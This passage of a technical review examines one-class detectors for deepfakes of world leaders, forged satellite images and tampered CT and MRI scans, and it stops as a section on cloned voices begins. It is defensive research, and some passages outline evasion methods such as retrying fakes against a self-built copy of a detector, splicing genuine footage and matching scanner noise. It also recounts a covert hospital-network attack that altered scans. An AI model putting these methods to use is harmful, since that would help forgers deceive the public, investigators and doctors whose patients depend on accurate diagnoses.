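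They set the threshold to accept 95% of the genuine training clips when the detector used the face or gestures alone, and 99% when it used both. At these settings, the detector flagged 17.4% of lip-sync clips using the face alone, 12.1% using gestures alone, and 94.9% using both. Later that year, Boháček and Farid (2022), in *Protecting world leaders against deep fakes using facial, gestural, and vocal mannerisms*, added eight numbers that describe the sound of the voice, which raised the number of correlations to 780. The table gives the share of clips that the published version flags when it accepts about 99% of genuine test clips.

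| Measurements | Seven other world leaders | 250 other people | Lip-sync fakes | Surrender video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 93.5% | 85.4% | 16.7% | 86.2% |
| Gestures | 61.0% | 61.1% | 8.3% | 24.4% |
| Voice | 41.3% | 0% | 34.6% | 99.7% |
| Face and gestures | 100% | 100% | 95.1% | 100% |
| Gestures and voice | 88.9% | 62.0% | 60.6% | 100% |
| Voice and face | 99.8% | 76.6% | 94.2% | 100% |
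| All three | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The videos of the 250 other people have no sound, which is why the detector caught none of them from voice alone. The world leaders and the other people stand in for fakes, on the assumption that the person driving a fake doesn't move like Zelenskyy. This assumption fits face swaps and puppet-master fakes but hardly applies to lip-sync fakes, which show Zelenskyy's own head and arms.

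Combining the groups probably helps against lip-sync fakes because it adds correlations between them. If the forger redraws the mouth to fit a new soundtrack, the mouth and arms each move plausibly but no longer in step with each other. Some of Zelenskyy's habits are very specific. He tends to gesture with his left arm while the right hangs at his side, and his smile turns up slightly on the right and down on the left.

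The perfect results in the last row need caution for two reasons. The tests contained only about three minutes of actual deepfakes, two commissioned from a company and one from the surrender video. Consecutive genuine clips also overlap almost completely. Boháček and Farid's first paper describes 10-second clips overlapping by five seconds, but 506 minutes of video would then yield about 6,000 clips, not the 157,752 reported. The published version indicates a new clip roughly every sixth of a second, which fits that count much better.

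Neighbouring clips therefore share about 98% of their footage. Boháček and Farid divided the clips at random between training and testing, so nearly every genuine test clip had a near-duplicate in the training data. The 99% acceptance rate shows that the detector recognises footage it has practically seen, but not how many genuine clips of a new speech it would wrongly flag. The overlap could also make the detector look better at catching fakes than it is. A region fitted very tightly around the training clips would accept their near-duplicates and reject nearly everything else, including genuine footage from a new occasion. Agarwal and colleagues, who kept training and test segments apart, did find such a problem with Obama's interviews.

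Boháček and Farid expect such detectors to resist attack, but did not test this. They argue that the programs that make fakes contain no information about a person's habits, and that in 2022 these programs produced one frame or a few at a time, while the detector analyses ten seconds. Text-to-video generators now produce several seconds of picture and sound together, so the second argument is much weaker. Boháček and Farid also decided not to release the trained model publicly, because a forger could use it to check how realistic a fake is. They offered it instead to news organisations, government agencies and forensic researchers.

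### Detectors that need only a few reference videos

Boháček and Farid found that a model of one person needs at least eight hours of video, which few people outside politics and entertainment have. A newer design trains a network on thousands of other speakers to learn what makes one person's face or voice different from another's. After training, it needs only a small reference set of genuine videos of the protected person.

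*ID-Reveal* (Cozzolino, Rössler and colleagues, 2020) describes an early detector of this kind. It fits a three-dimensional face model to each frame and keeps 62 numbers: 40 for the shape of the face, 10 for the expression and 12 for the position of the head. A network turns about two seconds of these numbers into a point in an abstract space. The network is trained on videos of 5,120 people to place points from the same person close together and points from different people far apart.

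The training also includes a second network, which is trained to make one person's expressions pass as another's. This is a limited form of imitation attack. The second network works on single frames, so it can alter the apparent shape of a face but can't imitate the timing of a person's movements. This pushes the detector to rely on movement.

On heavily compressed reenactments, ID-Reveal reached an AUC of 0.90, while the winning detector from the Deepfake Detection Challenge scored 0.47. ID-Reveal's accuracy was 82%, lower than one would expect from its AUC, because Cozzolino and colleagues used a single threshold for every person, which they had set using four real and four fake videos.

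Their next detector, POI-Forensics, set the threshold in a better way. (POI stands for "person of interest", the field's term for the protected person.) In Cozzolino, Pianese and colleagues (2022), *Audio-Visual Person-of-Interest DeepFake Detection*, one network looks at the face and another listens to the voice in each three-second segment, and each produces a list of 256 numbers, *x*. The similarity of two segments *c* and *k* is

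*S*(*c*, *k*) = −‖*x*(*c*) − *x*(*k*)‖² / τ,

where τ is a fixed scale. Training uses real videos only, with 4,608 people for learning and another 512 for checking progress. For each segment it minimises

−log( Σ over the same person *e*^*S* / Σ over everyone *e*^*S* ).

If segments of the same person contribute 8 to the denominator and segments of other people contribute 2, the fraction is 0.8 and the penalty is 0.22. If the shares are reversed, the penalty is 1.61. This method, called contrastive training, teaches the networks to tell people apart without using any fakes.

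To protect somebody new, the operator supplies at least ten genuine videos of about 30 seconds each, which makes about 100 segments. The detector finds the reference segment most similar to each segment of the suspect video. In the space of the 256 numbers, it therefore accepts whatever falls inside one of many small balls around the reference segments, which is again a closed region. To choose the size of the balls, it compares the person's genuine segments with those from their other genuine videos and records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the similarities. A new segment with similarity *S* then scores

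*z* = (*S* − μ) / σ.

If genuine scores follow a bell curve, 10% of them fall below −1.28, so a threshold there gives a 10% false positive rate, and no fakes are needed to set it. If a politician's genuine segments have an average similarity of −40 with a standard deviation of 10, a segment with a similarity of −55 scores −1.5 and looks suspicious. The same similarity would be normal for someone whose manner varies more. The detector averages these scores over the whole video.

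The 10% is approximate because the final score is the lowest of three indices, one for the face, one for the voice and one for the two together. If the indices were independent, at least one would fall below −1.28 for 27% of genuine segments, although averaging over a video lowers this rate. Even an exact 10% would be far too high where fakes are rare.

A varied reference set helped more than a long one. A single reference video, however long, never gave an AUC above 0.84, but 40 or more segments from several videos gave about 0.92. Detection was still weaker for faces in profile, probably because most training videos show people from the front. *Guard Me If You Know Me* (2025) extends the approach to still images, again using a handful of authentic pictures of each protected person.

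### Compression and the adversarial attack

On four collections of fakes, POI-Forensics had an average AUC of 0.946 at high quality and 0.939 after heavy compression of both picture and sound. The contest winner fell from 0.920 to 0.714 on the same videos, and ID-Reveal from 0.870 to 0.840. This is good evidence that detectors based on a person's identity still work after social media has degraded a video's quality. Compression does not test resistance to adversarial attack, however, which Cozzolino and colleagues also claimed.

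That claim rests on one experiment with KoDF, a large Korean collection of fakes. The collection includes videos that its makers had altered with the fast gradient sign method, which changes each pixel once, by a fixed amount, in whichever direction most misleads a given classifier:

*x′* = *x* + ε · sign(∇*L*),

where ∇*L* shows how the classifier's error *L* responds to each pixel. The classifier they attacked was an ordinary two-class detector built on a network called EfficientNet-B4. Cozzolino and colleagues then ran the altered videos through ten detectors, with POI-Forensics restricted to the picture because the attack had left the sound alone.

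| Detector | AUC on attacked videos | Fakes caught at a 10% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| POI-Forensics, picture only | 0.805 | 49.6% |
| ICT-Ref, which also uses reference videos | 0.780 | 48.2% |
| ID-Reveal | 0.734 | 27.6% |
| Contest winner | 0.615 | 23.7% |
| Six others | 0.471 to 0.615 | 3.7% to 19.1% |

The attack was designed against a general classifier, not POI-Forensics, so the experiment measures transfer, and the comparison favours the detectors that use references. The contest winner is a group of networks from the same EfficientNet family as the attacked classifier, which made that classifier a fairly close substitute. POI-Forensics had a different design and was trained on a different task, and Mavali and colleagues found that attacks achieve much less when the substitute is unrelated to the target. The attack also used a single step, which makes it among the weakest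 available.

The attack may have barely worked on POI-Forensics. In a separate test, Cozzolino and colleagues added strong random noise to KoDF videos, with typical changes of between 11 and 57 brightness steps, and the picture-only detector scored 0.791. This noise was not designed to fool the detector, yet it hurt it about as much as the adversarial perturbation did, though the size of the noise and the choice of videos may have differed. Cozzolino and colleagues give no score for the attacked videos before the attack. In a later test in *MOTIF* (Affatato, Mandelli and colleagues, 2026), the picture-only version had an AUC of 0.845 on ordinary KoDF fakes. The two tests chose videos and averaged scores differently, but the attack may have lowered the AUC by only a few hundredths.

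The code for POI-Forensics is public, so an attack designed for it would be straightforward to set up. The face network turns ordinary pixels into 256 numbers, and an attacker could adjust the pixels to move those numbers towards the nearest reference segment. Biggio and colleagues used the same idea in 2013 to pull malicious files towards regions full of legitimate ones. Similar networks for face recognition are known to be vulnerable. *Detecting Deepfake Talking Heads from Facial Biometric Anomalies* (Norman and Farid, 2025) cites a real-world adversarial attack on the widely used ArcFace network.

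Detectors that first reduce the face to tracked movements might be harder to attack this way, since a change to the pixels has to fool the tracker as well. But trackers are usually neural networks too, and OpenFace2 wasn't designed to resist attacks. A small perturbation might make the tracker's output match the politician's movements even when the fake's movements don't.

### Face swaps, borrowed movements and new lips

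MOTIF (Affatato and colleagues, October 2026) is the same kind of detector as ID-Reveal. It fits a face model to each frame, tracks the resulting numbers over three seconds and compares them with reference videos. A second branch follows 968 points on the lips and subtracts their average position, so that it measures how the lips move rather than their shape at rest. MOTIF trains only on real videos. The table compares its AUC with those of the two older detectors and of LipForensics, a two-class detector built on a lip-reading network to detect irregular mouth movements.

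| Type of fake and collection | POI-Forensics, picture only | ID-Reveal | MOTIF | LipForensics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face swap, FakeAVCeleb | 0.816 | 0.689 | 0.908 | 0.965 |
| Face swap, DeepSpeak | 0.949 | 0.939 | 0.994 | 0.841 |
| Face swap, KoDF | 0.954 | 0.936 | 0.969 | 0.887 |
| Reenactment, DeepSpeak | 0.651 | 0.722 | 0.880 | 0.937 |
| Reenactment, KoDF | 0.711 | 0.670 | 0.897 | 0.912 |
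| Lip-sync, FakeAVCeleb | 0.528 | 0.597 | 0.637 | 0.957 |
| Lip-sync, DeepSpeak | 0.434 | 0.644 | 0.873 | 0.978 |
| Lip-sync, KoDF | 0.809 | 0.872 | 0.972 | 0.996 |

The detectors that compare a video with the real person are good at face swaps, where the wrong person supplies the movements or the face. They are weaker on reenactments and weakest, on average, on lip-sync fakes, which leave identity and head motion intact. POI-Forensics without sound did no better than guessing on two of the three lip-sync collections, and the two-class detector beat all three identity-based detectors on all three collections. With sound, POI-Forensics would usually have a cloned voice to detect as well, but not if the forger used the person's real voice. On fakes that altered only the picture, the version with sound had an AUC of 0.714 and caught 37% of fakes at a false positive rate of 10%.

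Compression put MOTIF ahead of LipForensics overall. MOTIF's average AUC fell from 0.908 to 0.862, while LipForensics' fell from 0.952 to 0.704. On lip-sync fakes, though, the two ended up about level, with 0.605, 0.715 and 0.949 for MOTIF and 0.591, 0.740 and 0.967 for LipForensics. Affatato and colleagues tested no adversarial attacks. Their paper also gives slightly different figures in different places for what appears to be the same model, such as 0.674 and 0.637 for lip-sync fakes in FakeAVCeleb.

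The same paper raises doubts about what this family of detectors measures. Affatato and colleagues retrained their detector on different parts of the face model. The full set of numbers, tracked over time, gave an average AUC of 0.906. The shape of the face alone, averaged over the clip to remove all movement, gave 0.894. Detectors meant to recognise how a person moves may therefore rely mostly on the face's three-dimensional shape. If so, a forger who reproduced that shape accurately would have most of what is needed to evade them, without imitating any mannerism. The result does not apply directly to the models of Obama and Zelenskyy, which use correlations between movements and contain no measure of face shape.

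The lip-sync scores for KoDF also look too high. KoDF and FakeAVCeleb both used Wav2Lip to make their lip-sync fakes, yet MOTIF's main branch scored 0.964 on KoDF and 0.583 on FakeAVCeleb. Either the redrawn mouth disturbs the fitted face more in KoDF, or KoDF's real and fake videos differ in some way unrelated to the lips. The same group's earlier detector, *CUPID* (Affatato, Mandelli and colleagues, 2026), compares flattened maps of facial skin. The group excluded lip-sync fakes from its tests because they leave the identity cues unchanged.

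Norman and Farid detected lip-sync fakes without a model of the person, using ArcFace to measure how similar the face is to itself across all pairs of frames in one video. A real face varies by a characteristic amount, and a faked one varies more or less than that. They trained a classifier on nine statistics of these similarities from real and fake videos, so it is a two-class detector despite the word "anomalies" in the paper's title. It was 97.1% accurate on lip-sync fakes when trained on them and 80.7% when trained on face swaps.

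The detector also lost accuracy on videos unlike those it was trained on. Cutting the videos' data rate to 75% lowered its accuracy on face swaps from 96.6% to 71.6%, and on an older collection it was 48.3% accurate, no better than guessing. Retraining on examples of these videos raised accuracy to at least 94.9%. Measuring facial identity is evidently not enough to make a detector robust if its decision boundary still depends on the fakes in the training data.

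### What the forger can do with the same footage

Attackers can easily get genuine recordings of public figures, so a lack of training data doesn't protect narrow detectors for these people from evasion. Boháček and Farid took their footage from YouTube and the Ukrainian president's website, and they say that such data can be collected in hours. They also published the list of measurements, the clip length and the type of classifier, and the tracking programs are free. A forger could build a close copy of the Zelenskyy model without seeing the original, so withholding it gives limited protection.

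The simplest way to use such a copy is to keep generating clips, without adversarial perturbation, until one passes. Before the voice was added, the published detector missed about 5% of lip-sync clips. If each attempt were an independent draw, a forger would need about 20 attempts to get one 10-second clip accepted, and could check each one at home. A longer speech would be much harder, because every clip would have to pass, including those that straddle two attempts. Three minutes of deepfakes is too little to show how many attempts the full version would require.

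A more ambitious forger could train a generator to match the copy's correlations, much as ID-Reveal's opponent network learns to match a face. Norman and Farid describe a similar attack on their own detector, in which an adversary changes the face in each frame until the similarities look natural. They expect this to be possible but "not trivial". The papers on the Obama, Zelenskyy, ID-Reveal, POI-Forensics and MOTIF detectors report no attack by an opponent who knows what the detector measures and tries to imitate it. The comic impersonators come closest to a test of deliberate imitation.

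A forger can also use this footage to copy Zelenskyy's gestures, either by redrawing the mouth in a real speech with the right setting or by using the movements from that speech to animate an artificial picture of him. Most of the habits in the fake are then genuine, so the detector has to rely on how well the mouth and voice fit with the rest. Boháček and Farid's full model did this well on the few fakes they had, but the reference-based detectors, which look mainly at the face, mostly did it badly.

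Some scoring rules would make genuine footage even more useful to a forger. MOTIF scores a video by the highest similarity between any of its three-second windows and any window in the reference set. A fake that opens with three seconds of a real address would score at least as high as those three seconds alone, however bad the rest was. Affatato and colleagues do not test this attack, and an operator could prevent it by scoring each window separately. POI-Forensics averages over the video instead. If nine segments score −3 and one spliced genuine segment scores 0, the average is −2.7, and the detector still flags the video.

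## Satellite images and medical scans

Satellite sensors and medical scanners are more consistent than people. A politician moves differently in a speech and in an interview, and that difference alone can make a detector flag genuine footage. By contrast, every image from one satellite passes through the same sensor and much the same processing, and a hospital knows which scanner produced each scan. If evasion is harder when genuine examples vary less, the effect should appear in these two domains.

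### Why detectors for ordinary photographs fail on satellite images

Altered satellite images have already spread as misinformation. *Manipulation Detection in Satellite Images Using Vision Transformer* (Horváth, Baireddy and colleagues, 2021) mentions images connected with the shooting-down of a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine, with Australia's bushfires and with fake Chinese bridges.

Many detectors for photographs look for traces of the way a phone or camera makes a picture. A typical camera records one colour at each pixel and calculates the other two from neighbouring pixels, which leaves a pattern that repeats every two pixels. DemosaicingNet looks for places where this pattern breaks. Noiseprint extracts a faint fingerprint that differs between camera models, and Splicebuster compares the fine texture of different parts of the picture. All three should reveal an object pasted in from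 another photograph.

Satellites make pictures differently from ordinary cameras. Abady, Cannas and colleagues (2022) explain in *An Overview on the Generation and Detection of Synthetic and Manipulated Satellite Images* that many satellites carry a line of sensors and record the ground in long strips as they move. Software stitches the strips together, corrects the brightness values and recalculates the pixels to project the picture onto a map. Sentinel-2, the European Space Agency's pair of satellites for monitoring land, records 13 bands of light, only three of which are the red, green and blue of a photograph. Each pixel covers 10, 20 or 60 metres of ground, depending on the band. The files have 4,096 brightness levels (12 bits), compared with 256 in an ordinary image file. Radar satellites send out their own pulses and record the echoes, so their images contain no colours.

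### Enclosing genuine patches

*Satellite Image Forgery Detection and Localization Using GAN and One-Class Classifier* (Yarlagadda, Güera and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector for images from one Landsat satellite. The detector cuts each image into patches of 64 × 64 pixels in three colours, which makes 12,288 numbers per patch. An autoencoder's encoder compresses these to 2,048 numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the patch from them. Both learn only from genuine patches.

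During training, a third network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish rebuilt patches from real ones, while the encoder and decoder are trained to produce patches that it classifies as real. This setup, a generative adversarial network (GAN), pushes the encoder to keep details that a plain comparison of pixels would neglect. Yarlagadda and colleagues then discard the decoder and discriminator and fit a one-class support vector machine to the encoder's 2,048-number representations of genuine patches. An image receives the score of its least genuine-looking patch.

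The system was trained on 8,664 patches from 30 images and tested on 100 other images, half of which contained pasted objects such as planes and clouds. The AUC was 0.797 for objects about 32 pixels wide, 0.920 for 64 pixels and 0.972 for 128 pixels. Without the discriminator, the figures were only slightly lower, at 0.784, 0.904 and 0.950.

Scoring an image by its worst patch makes sense when a forgery covers only a small area, but it raises the false alarm rate. An image of 650 × 650 pixels, the size used in the study, holds about 100 non-overlapping patches. If 1% of genuine patches looked suspicious, independently of each other, 63% of genuine images would contain at least one. To keep the false positive rate for whole images at 5%, only about one genuine patch in 2,000 could look suspicious.

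The detector can also mark which pixels are forged, a task known as localisation. Its localisation AUC was 0.902, 0.961 and 0.974 for the three object sizes. These figures make the detector look better than it is, because forged pixels are so rare. A 32-pixel object fills about 1,000 of the image's 422,500 pixels, so a map that wrongly marked 1% of the genuine pixels would contain about four times as many false marks as forged pixels.

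Yarlagadda and colleagues define a forgery as an insertion of pixels from a different device, such as an ordinary camera, and leave other kinds of forgery to future work. Their detector may have learned to recognise that the pixels are foreign, which is useful against a careless forger. But a careful forger could cover an airfield with forest from another image by the same satellite. The encoder learned to treat such pixels as genuine, so only the seam would reveal the forgery.

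### Smaller objects and sharper maps

The same laboratory at Purdue University then tried several ways of modelling genuine patches. *Anomaly-Based Manipulation Detection in Satellite Images* (Horvath, Guera and colleagues, 2019) introduced Sat-SVDD, which trains the encoder and the enclosing region together instead of separately, as before. The encoder φ learns to place every genuine patch *x* close to a fixed centre *c* by making ‖φ(*x*) − *c*‖² small on average, and the detector flags any patch whose encoding falls outside a sphere around *c*.

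A year later Horváth, Mas Montserrat and colleagues (2020), in *Manipulation Detection in Satellite Images Using Deep Belief Networks*, dropped the enclosing region and used reconstruction error. Their network (an older type, the deep belief network) learns to rebuild genuine patches, on the expectation that it will rebuild forged ones badly. The errors form a map *M* of the image, and the image's score is

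*d* = (max(*M*) − mean(*M*)) / standard deviation of *M*.

This measures how far the most anomalous spot stands out from the rest of the same image. A genuine image that is unusual throughout, such as a snow scene, can therefore pass as genuine, but so can a fully synthetic one.

They used Sentinel-2 images of Slovenia, each 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. They trained on 98 genuine images and tested on 95 more and 500 forgeries, each containing one of 19 objects such as a plane, a drone, a cloud or a plume of smoke. The table gives the AUC for deciding whether an image contains a forgery.

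| Width of object in pixels | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noiseprint | 0.477 | 0.472 | 0.508 | 0.567 | 0.554 |
| Splicebuster | 0.497 | 0.504 | 0.686 | 0.848 | 0.862 |
| Yarlagadda and colleagues | 0.507 | 0.596 | 0.759 | 0.815 | 0.838 |
| Sat-SVDD | 0.453 | 0.577 | 0.800 | 0.874 | 0.899 |
| Deep belief network | 0.582 | 0.685 | 0.826 | 0.883 | 0.896 |

Noiseprint, which depends on camera fingerprints, was close to guessing throughout. Splicebuster did much better than expected from the papers' general statement that camera tools fail on satellite images. It beat the Landsat detector on the two largest object sizes, probably because it only compares parts of the same image and needs no knowledge of the camera. No method worked well on the smallest objects. A 16-pixel object fills a sixteenth of a patch, so the patch's score mostly reflects the genuine pixels around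 the object.

Mas Montserrat, Horváth and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Autoregressive Ensembles for Satellite Imagery Manipulation Detection*, got round this by scoring single pixels. They used PixelCNN, a network that reads an image pixel by pixel and predicts how likely each value is, given the pixels it has already read. They took 50 versions of the network, saved at different moments of training and reading the image in one of eight directions, and averaged the probabilities. The suspicion score of pixel *i* is

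*I* = −log( (1/50) Σ *pₖ*(*xᵢ* | pixels already read) ).

The score is 1.6 if the networks give the actual value an average probability of 0.2, and 6.2 if they give it 0.002. The method extends to any number of bands by predicting each band from the ones before it, and to greater bit depths by having the network predict one of 2,048 values (11 bits) instead of 256.

They measured localisation by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of marked pixels that are really forged, and recall is the share of forged pixels that the map marks. Random guessing scores roughly the share of forged pixels in the image, which is at most 0.0003 for the smallest object and 0.07 for the largest.

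| Width of object in pixels | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noiseprint | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.025 | 0.046 | 0.078 |
| Splicebuster | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.078 | 0.312 | 0.485 |
| Yarlagadda and colleagues | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.025 | 0.183 | 0.378 |
| Sat-SVDD | 0.001 | 0.014 | 0.181 | 0.344 | 0.557 |
| Deep belief network | 0.075 | 0.133 | 0.317 | 0.405 | 0.488 |
| PixelCNN ensemble (gated version) | 0.463 | 0.538 | 0.611 | 0.656 | 0.728 |

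The gain on small objects is very large. But all 500 test images were forgeries, so the result does not show how often the ensemble would mark something in an unaltered image.

### Moving to another satellite

The vision transformer that Horváth and colleagues proposed in 2021 also rebuilds the image and maps the errors. A clean-up step then fills holes and deletes small specks. On the Slovenian images, its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall at one threshold) ranged from 0.215 for 16-pixel objects to 0.694 for 128-pixel objects, while the PixelCNN ensemble scored 0.028 to 0.190.

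This contradicts the PixelCNN results less than it seems to. A detector with a precision-recall area of 0.656 must have some threshold at which its F1 score is far above the 0.145 it scored for the same object size in the later test. The threshold used in that test probably didn't suit the detector. An operator with only genuine images would face the same difficulty, because they would have to choose the threshold without seeing any forgeries.

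They trained a second transformer on 28 genuine images from WorldView-3, a commercial satellite with much finer resolution. Retraining this way requires no new forgeries, but the performance did not carry over. On 859 forged WorldView-3 images, the F1 score was 0.364 with the clean-up step and 0.345 without it. The PixelCNN ensemble scored 0.341 and Splicebuster 0.337, so tailoring the detector to the satellite gained almost nothing.

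How much the inserted objects differed from their surroundings may explain much of this. In the WorldView-3 forgeries, Horváth and colleagues took the objects from images by another satellite, PlanetScope, and blended them in by several methods. The planes and drones in the Slovenian images stood out far more from their surroundings. The objects also varied more in size, and the training set was smaller, so the test can't show which difference was responsible. The results do fit the suspicion that these detectors are best at noticing pixels that obviously come from a different source.

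In *Sat U-Net*, Cannas, Bestagini and Tubaro (2022) report a fusion method that can move to a new satellite with only light retraining on a few images. It combines the maps from the PixelCNN ensemble and the transformer, but it learns how to combine them from forged examples, so it is not a one-class method.

### Generators that imitate the sensor

Generators can now alter a whole satellite image without pasting anything in, turning summer into winter or bare ground into vegetation across all 13 Sentinel-2 bands. In *A One-Class Classifier for the Detection of GAN Manipulated Multi-Spectral Satellite Images*, Abady, Dimitri and Barni (2024) trained an autoencoder for each band on 50,000 genuine images and flagged images with a high reconstruction error. The generators they tested against were also trained on Sentinel-2 images, largely the same ones as the detector, so the fakes closely resembled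 the sensor's real output.

At a false positive rate of 10%, the detectors for five of the infrared bands each caught between 97% and 100% of the fakes in every dataset. The detectors for the visible bands were less reliable. Depending on the dataset, the green one caught between 51% and 99%, and the red one between 55% and 98%. If a forger publishes only an ordinary colour picture, the infrared bands are not available to check.

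For comparison, a two-class network trained on all 13 bands caught every fake from the generators in its training data. The better version of this network caught 71% to 100% of fakes from other datasets, depending on the pair of datasets. The one-class detector therefore generalises better in the infrared but has no clear advantage in the visible bands.

The one-class detector did much better in a further test on 140 generated city views from a website. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 100% of them using the red or blue channel and 96% using green, while the two-class network caught 72%. However, the detector may have flagged the images because they did not come from Sentinel-2, the source of all the genuine images used to set the threshold. In that case it would also have flagged real images from the source the generator learned from, which is unknown. The test could not check this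 because the city collection contained no genuine images.

### Tumours that radiologists believed

In medical scans, a forger can cause a wrong diagnosis by changing a tiny part of the image. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) showed this with CT scans, which combine X-ray measurements into a three-dimensional picture of the body. The program cuts out a small cube around a chosen spot in the lung, blanks its centre and uses a GAN to fill the gap to match the surrounding tissue. A GAN trained on cancerous tissue adds tumours, and another trained on healthy tissue removes them. Because rescaling blurs the cube, the program measures the noise in the scan and adds noise of the same strength before pasting the cube back.

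The process is automatic, so malicious software could run it between the scanner and the radiologist's screen. In a security test at a hospital, Mirsky and colleagues covertly connected a device to the network, then intercepted and altered scans.

They then asked three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, to diagnose 80 scans without telling them about the tampering. Thirty scans contained added tumours and another thirty had real tumours removed. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of the scans with added tumours, and missed it in 81 of 90 readings of the scans with tumours removed. In a second trial with 20 scans, the radiologists knew about the attack, but it still succeeded for 70% of added tumours and 90% of removals (the paper's introduction gives 60% and 87%). When asked to spot the tampering, they were 61% accurate for additions and 39% for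 removals.

Cruder forgeries did not fool a radiologist in one test. Mirsky and colleagues pasted ready-made tumours into ten scans, and the radiologist recognised all ten as fake, but also judged three of ten genuine tumours to be fake.

A forensic method for camera sensor noise failed on the altered scans because the calculation that turns X-ray measurements into a picture changes the noise. Mirsky and colleagues recommend that the scanner attach a digital signature to each scan, which would expose any later change. The standard file format for medical images already allows such signatures, but the researchers had not seen a hospital system use them.

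### Back-in-Time Diffusion

Grabovski, Yasur and colleagues (2024), in *Back-in-Time Diffusion*, built an anomaly detector for such tampering from a diffusion model. A diffusion model learns by restoring images that somebody has deliberately spoiled. Training mixes a genuine image *x* with random noise *ε*,

*xₜ* = √*a* · *x* + √(1 − *a*) · *ε*,

where *a* is close to 1 for a lightly spoiled image and close to 0 for almost pure noise, and the network learns to predict the noise. To generate a picture, one starts from pure noise and lets the network remove a little at a time.

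Grabovski and colleagues treat a suspect scan as if it were a slightly noisy image, run one denoising step with the same network and measure how much the scan changes. The network was trained only on real scans, and fake tumours usually produce a larger change than real ones.

They tested the detector on CT scans of lungs and MRI scans of breasts, with tumours added or removed by CT-GAN or by the general-purpose image generator Stable Diffusion. Its average AUC for added tumours was 0.90, against 0.79 for the best competing detector that trains without fakes. For removed tumours, the average AUC was 0.96 against 0.91.

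The second average leaves out the CT scans from which CT-GAN had removed tumours. On those scans the AUC was 0.55, and the competing detectors were also close to guessing. With that dataset included, the average could not exceed 0.85 even if the other two scores were perfect. Grabovski and colleagues published the work in a journal in October 2025 with the same headline figures.

A single step worked best. With more steps on the MRI scans, the AUC for added tumours fell below 0.5. The authors explain that the network then removes the tumour and spoils much of the densely patterned breast tissue around it, so the change no longer indicates whether the tumour was real. In MRI, unlike in the satellite images, large additions were slightly harder to detect than small ones. Stable Diffusion redraws more of the scan when the tumour is large, which leaves the detector less genuine tissue to compare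 with.

The tests cover only two generators. A dataset called *M3Dsynth* (2023) offers more than 8,000 altered lung scans from three generators for testing detectors.

The wider collection in *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025) covers six kinds of scan and twelve generators. The detector built with it outperformed human experts. Nobody seems to have tested Back-in-Time Diffusion on either collection.

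### When the genuine item is the odd one

Anomaly detection is hard to use for spotting tampered scans because disease is itself an anomaly. In *Diffusion Models with Implicit Guidance for Medical Anomaly Detection*, Bercea, Wiestler and colleagues use a diffusion model to turn a scan into a healthy-looking version of itself, then look for disease where the two differ. Back-in-Time Diffusion uses nearly the same procedure to detect tampering, which requires ignoring a real tumour and flagging a fake one.

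Grabovski and colleagues train on real scans both with and without tumours, so that the genuine class includes disease. Taking a single step probably helps too, since it affects fine texture more than anatomy. But the training data covers only conditions common enough to appear in it. A rare cancer or an unusual implant could still lie outside the genuine region, and a doctor who dismissed it as tampering would harm the patient.

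Training a detector on fakes does not eliminate false alarms. *GAN-based Medical Image Small Region Forgery Detection via a Two-Stage Cascade Framework* (2022) describes a detector that was trained on CT-GAN's forgeries but still raised many false alarms on folds of clothing and calcified muscle. Doctors can easily dismiss those, but a false alarm on a real, odd-looking tumour would be harder to dismiss.

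False alarms are a serious problem here because tampered scans are presumably very rare. Mirsky and colleagues put the number of US CT scans in 2016 at about 79 million, so even a false positive rate of 0.1% would mean about 79,000 false alarms a year.

Satellite images pose a similar problem, because the objects that the Purdue researchers pasted in (clouds, smoke, planes and drones) also occur in genuine images. A detector could score well on their test by flagging smoke as unusual, and it would then flag a real fire. Mas Montserrat and colleagues state that their networks mark any region that differs from the training images, whatever the object is. A fair test would compare pasted smoke with real smoke from the same satellite, but the Purdue papers on the deep belief network, PixelCNN and the transformer do not include one. The images that people most want to verify, of explosions, floods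 or newly arrived military equipment, are also the least like the training data.

### No adaptive attack so far

Nobody appears to have published an adaptive attack on any of these satellite or scan detectors. The papers on the Landsat detector, the PixelCNN ensemble, the transformer and the 13-band detector also do not test adversarial perturbations or report how compressing or rescaling a finished forgery affects detection. The claim that narrow anomaly detectors resist evasion is therefore untested for both satellite images and medical scans.

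The closest evidence on evasion is the noise that CT-GAN adds to its forged scans. Mirsky and colleagues added it to hide blur from radiologists, years before Back-in-Time Diffusion existed, but it may explain why that detector could not find removed tumours. Healthy lung is mostly air, so removing a tumour leaves little except texture, and CT-GAN matched the strength of that texture to the scan. An added tumour also receives the noise, but it has its own structure, which gives the detector more to examine. If this explanation is right, a forger could hide removals from the detector by imitating the scanner's noise, without knowing anything about the detector.

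The infrared detectors caught nearly all the output of GANs trained on Sentinel-2 images, even though the GANs imitated the sensor. This suggests that the detectors resist evasion, but the evidence is weaker because no one had adjusted the GANs to lower the reconstruction error.

As with public figures, a forger could easily build a close substitute for the detector, because Landsat and Sentinel-2 images and a large collection of lung scans are free to download, and Grabovski et al. and Abady et al. have published their code. The forger could then adjust the forged pixels until the substitute rebuilt them well. As with the edited photographs, this need not spoil the forgery, because neither an airfield nor a tumour depends on the fine texture that these detectors measure.

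A forger cannot adjust a measurement that has not been taken yet. The two Sentinel-2 satellites pass over the same place every five days, and a hospital can scan a patient again. To make a forged airfield or tumour appear in the new image as well, the forger has to tamper with a second file or stay inside the network.

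## Cloned voices

Researchers have tested voice detectors against deliberate evasion far more than detectors of fake satellite images or scans, and the main public contest for voice detection now includes adversarial attacks. They have also trained the same network with and without a one-class objective, which makes the effect of that objective easier to see.

A voice detector estimates whether a person spoke the words in a recording or a program produced them. The program may be a text-to-speech system, which turns writing into speech, or a voice conversion system, which makes one person's speech sound like another's. Much of the research began as protection for speaker verification, software that checks a person's identity by voice. The main contest is therefore called ASVspoof, where ASV stands for automatic speaker verification. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026)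 traces how the contest's fakes developed from early statistical synthesis in 2015 to neural deepfakes and adversarial attacks.

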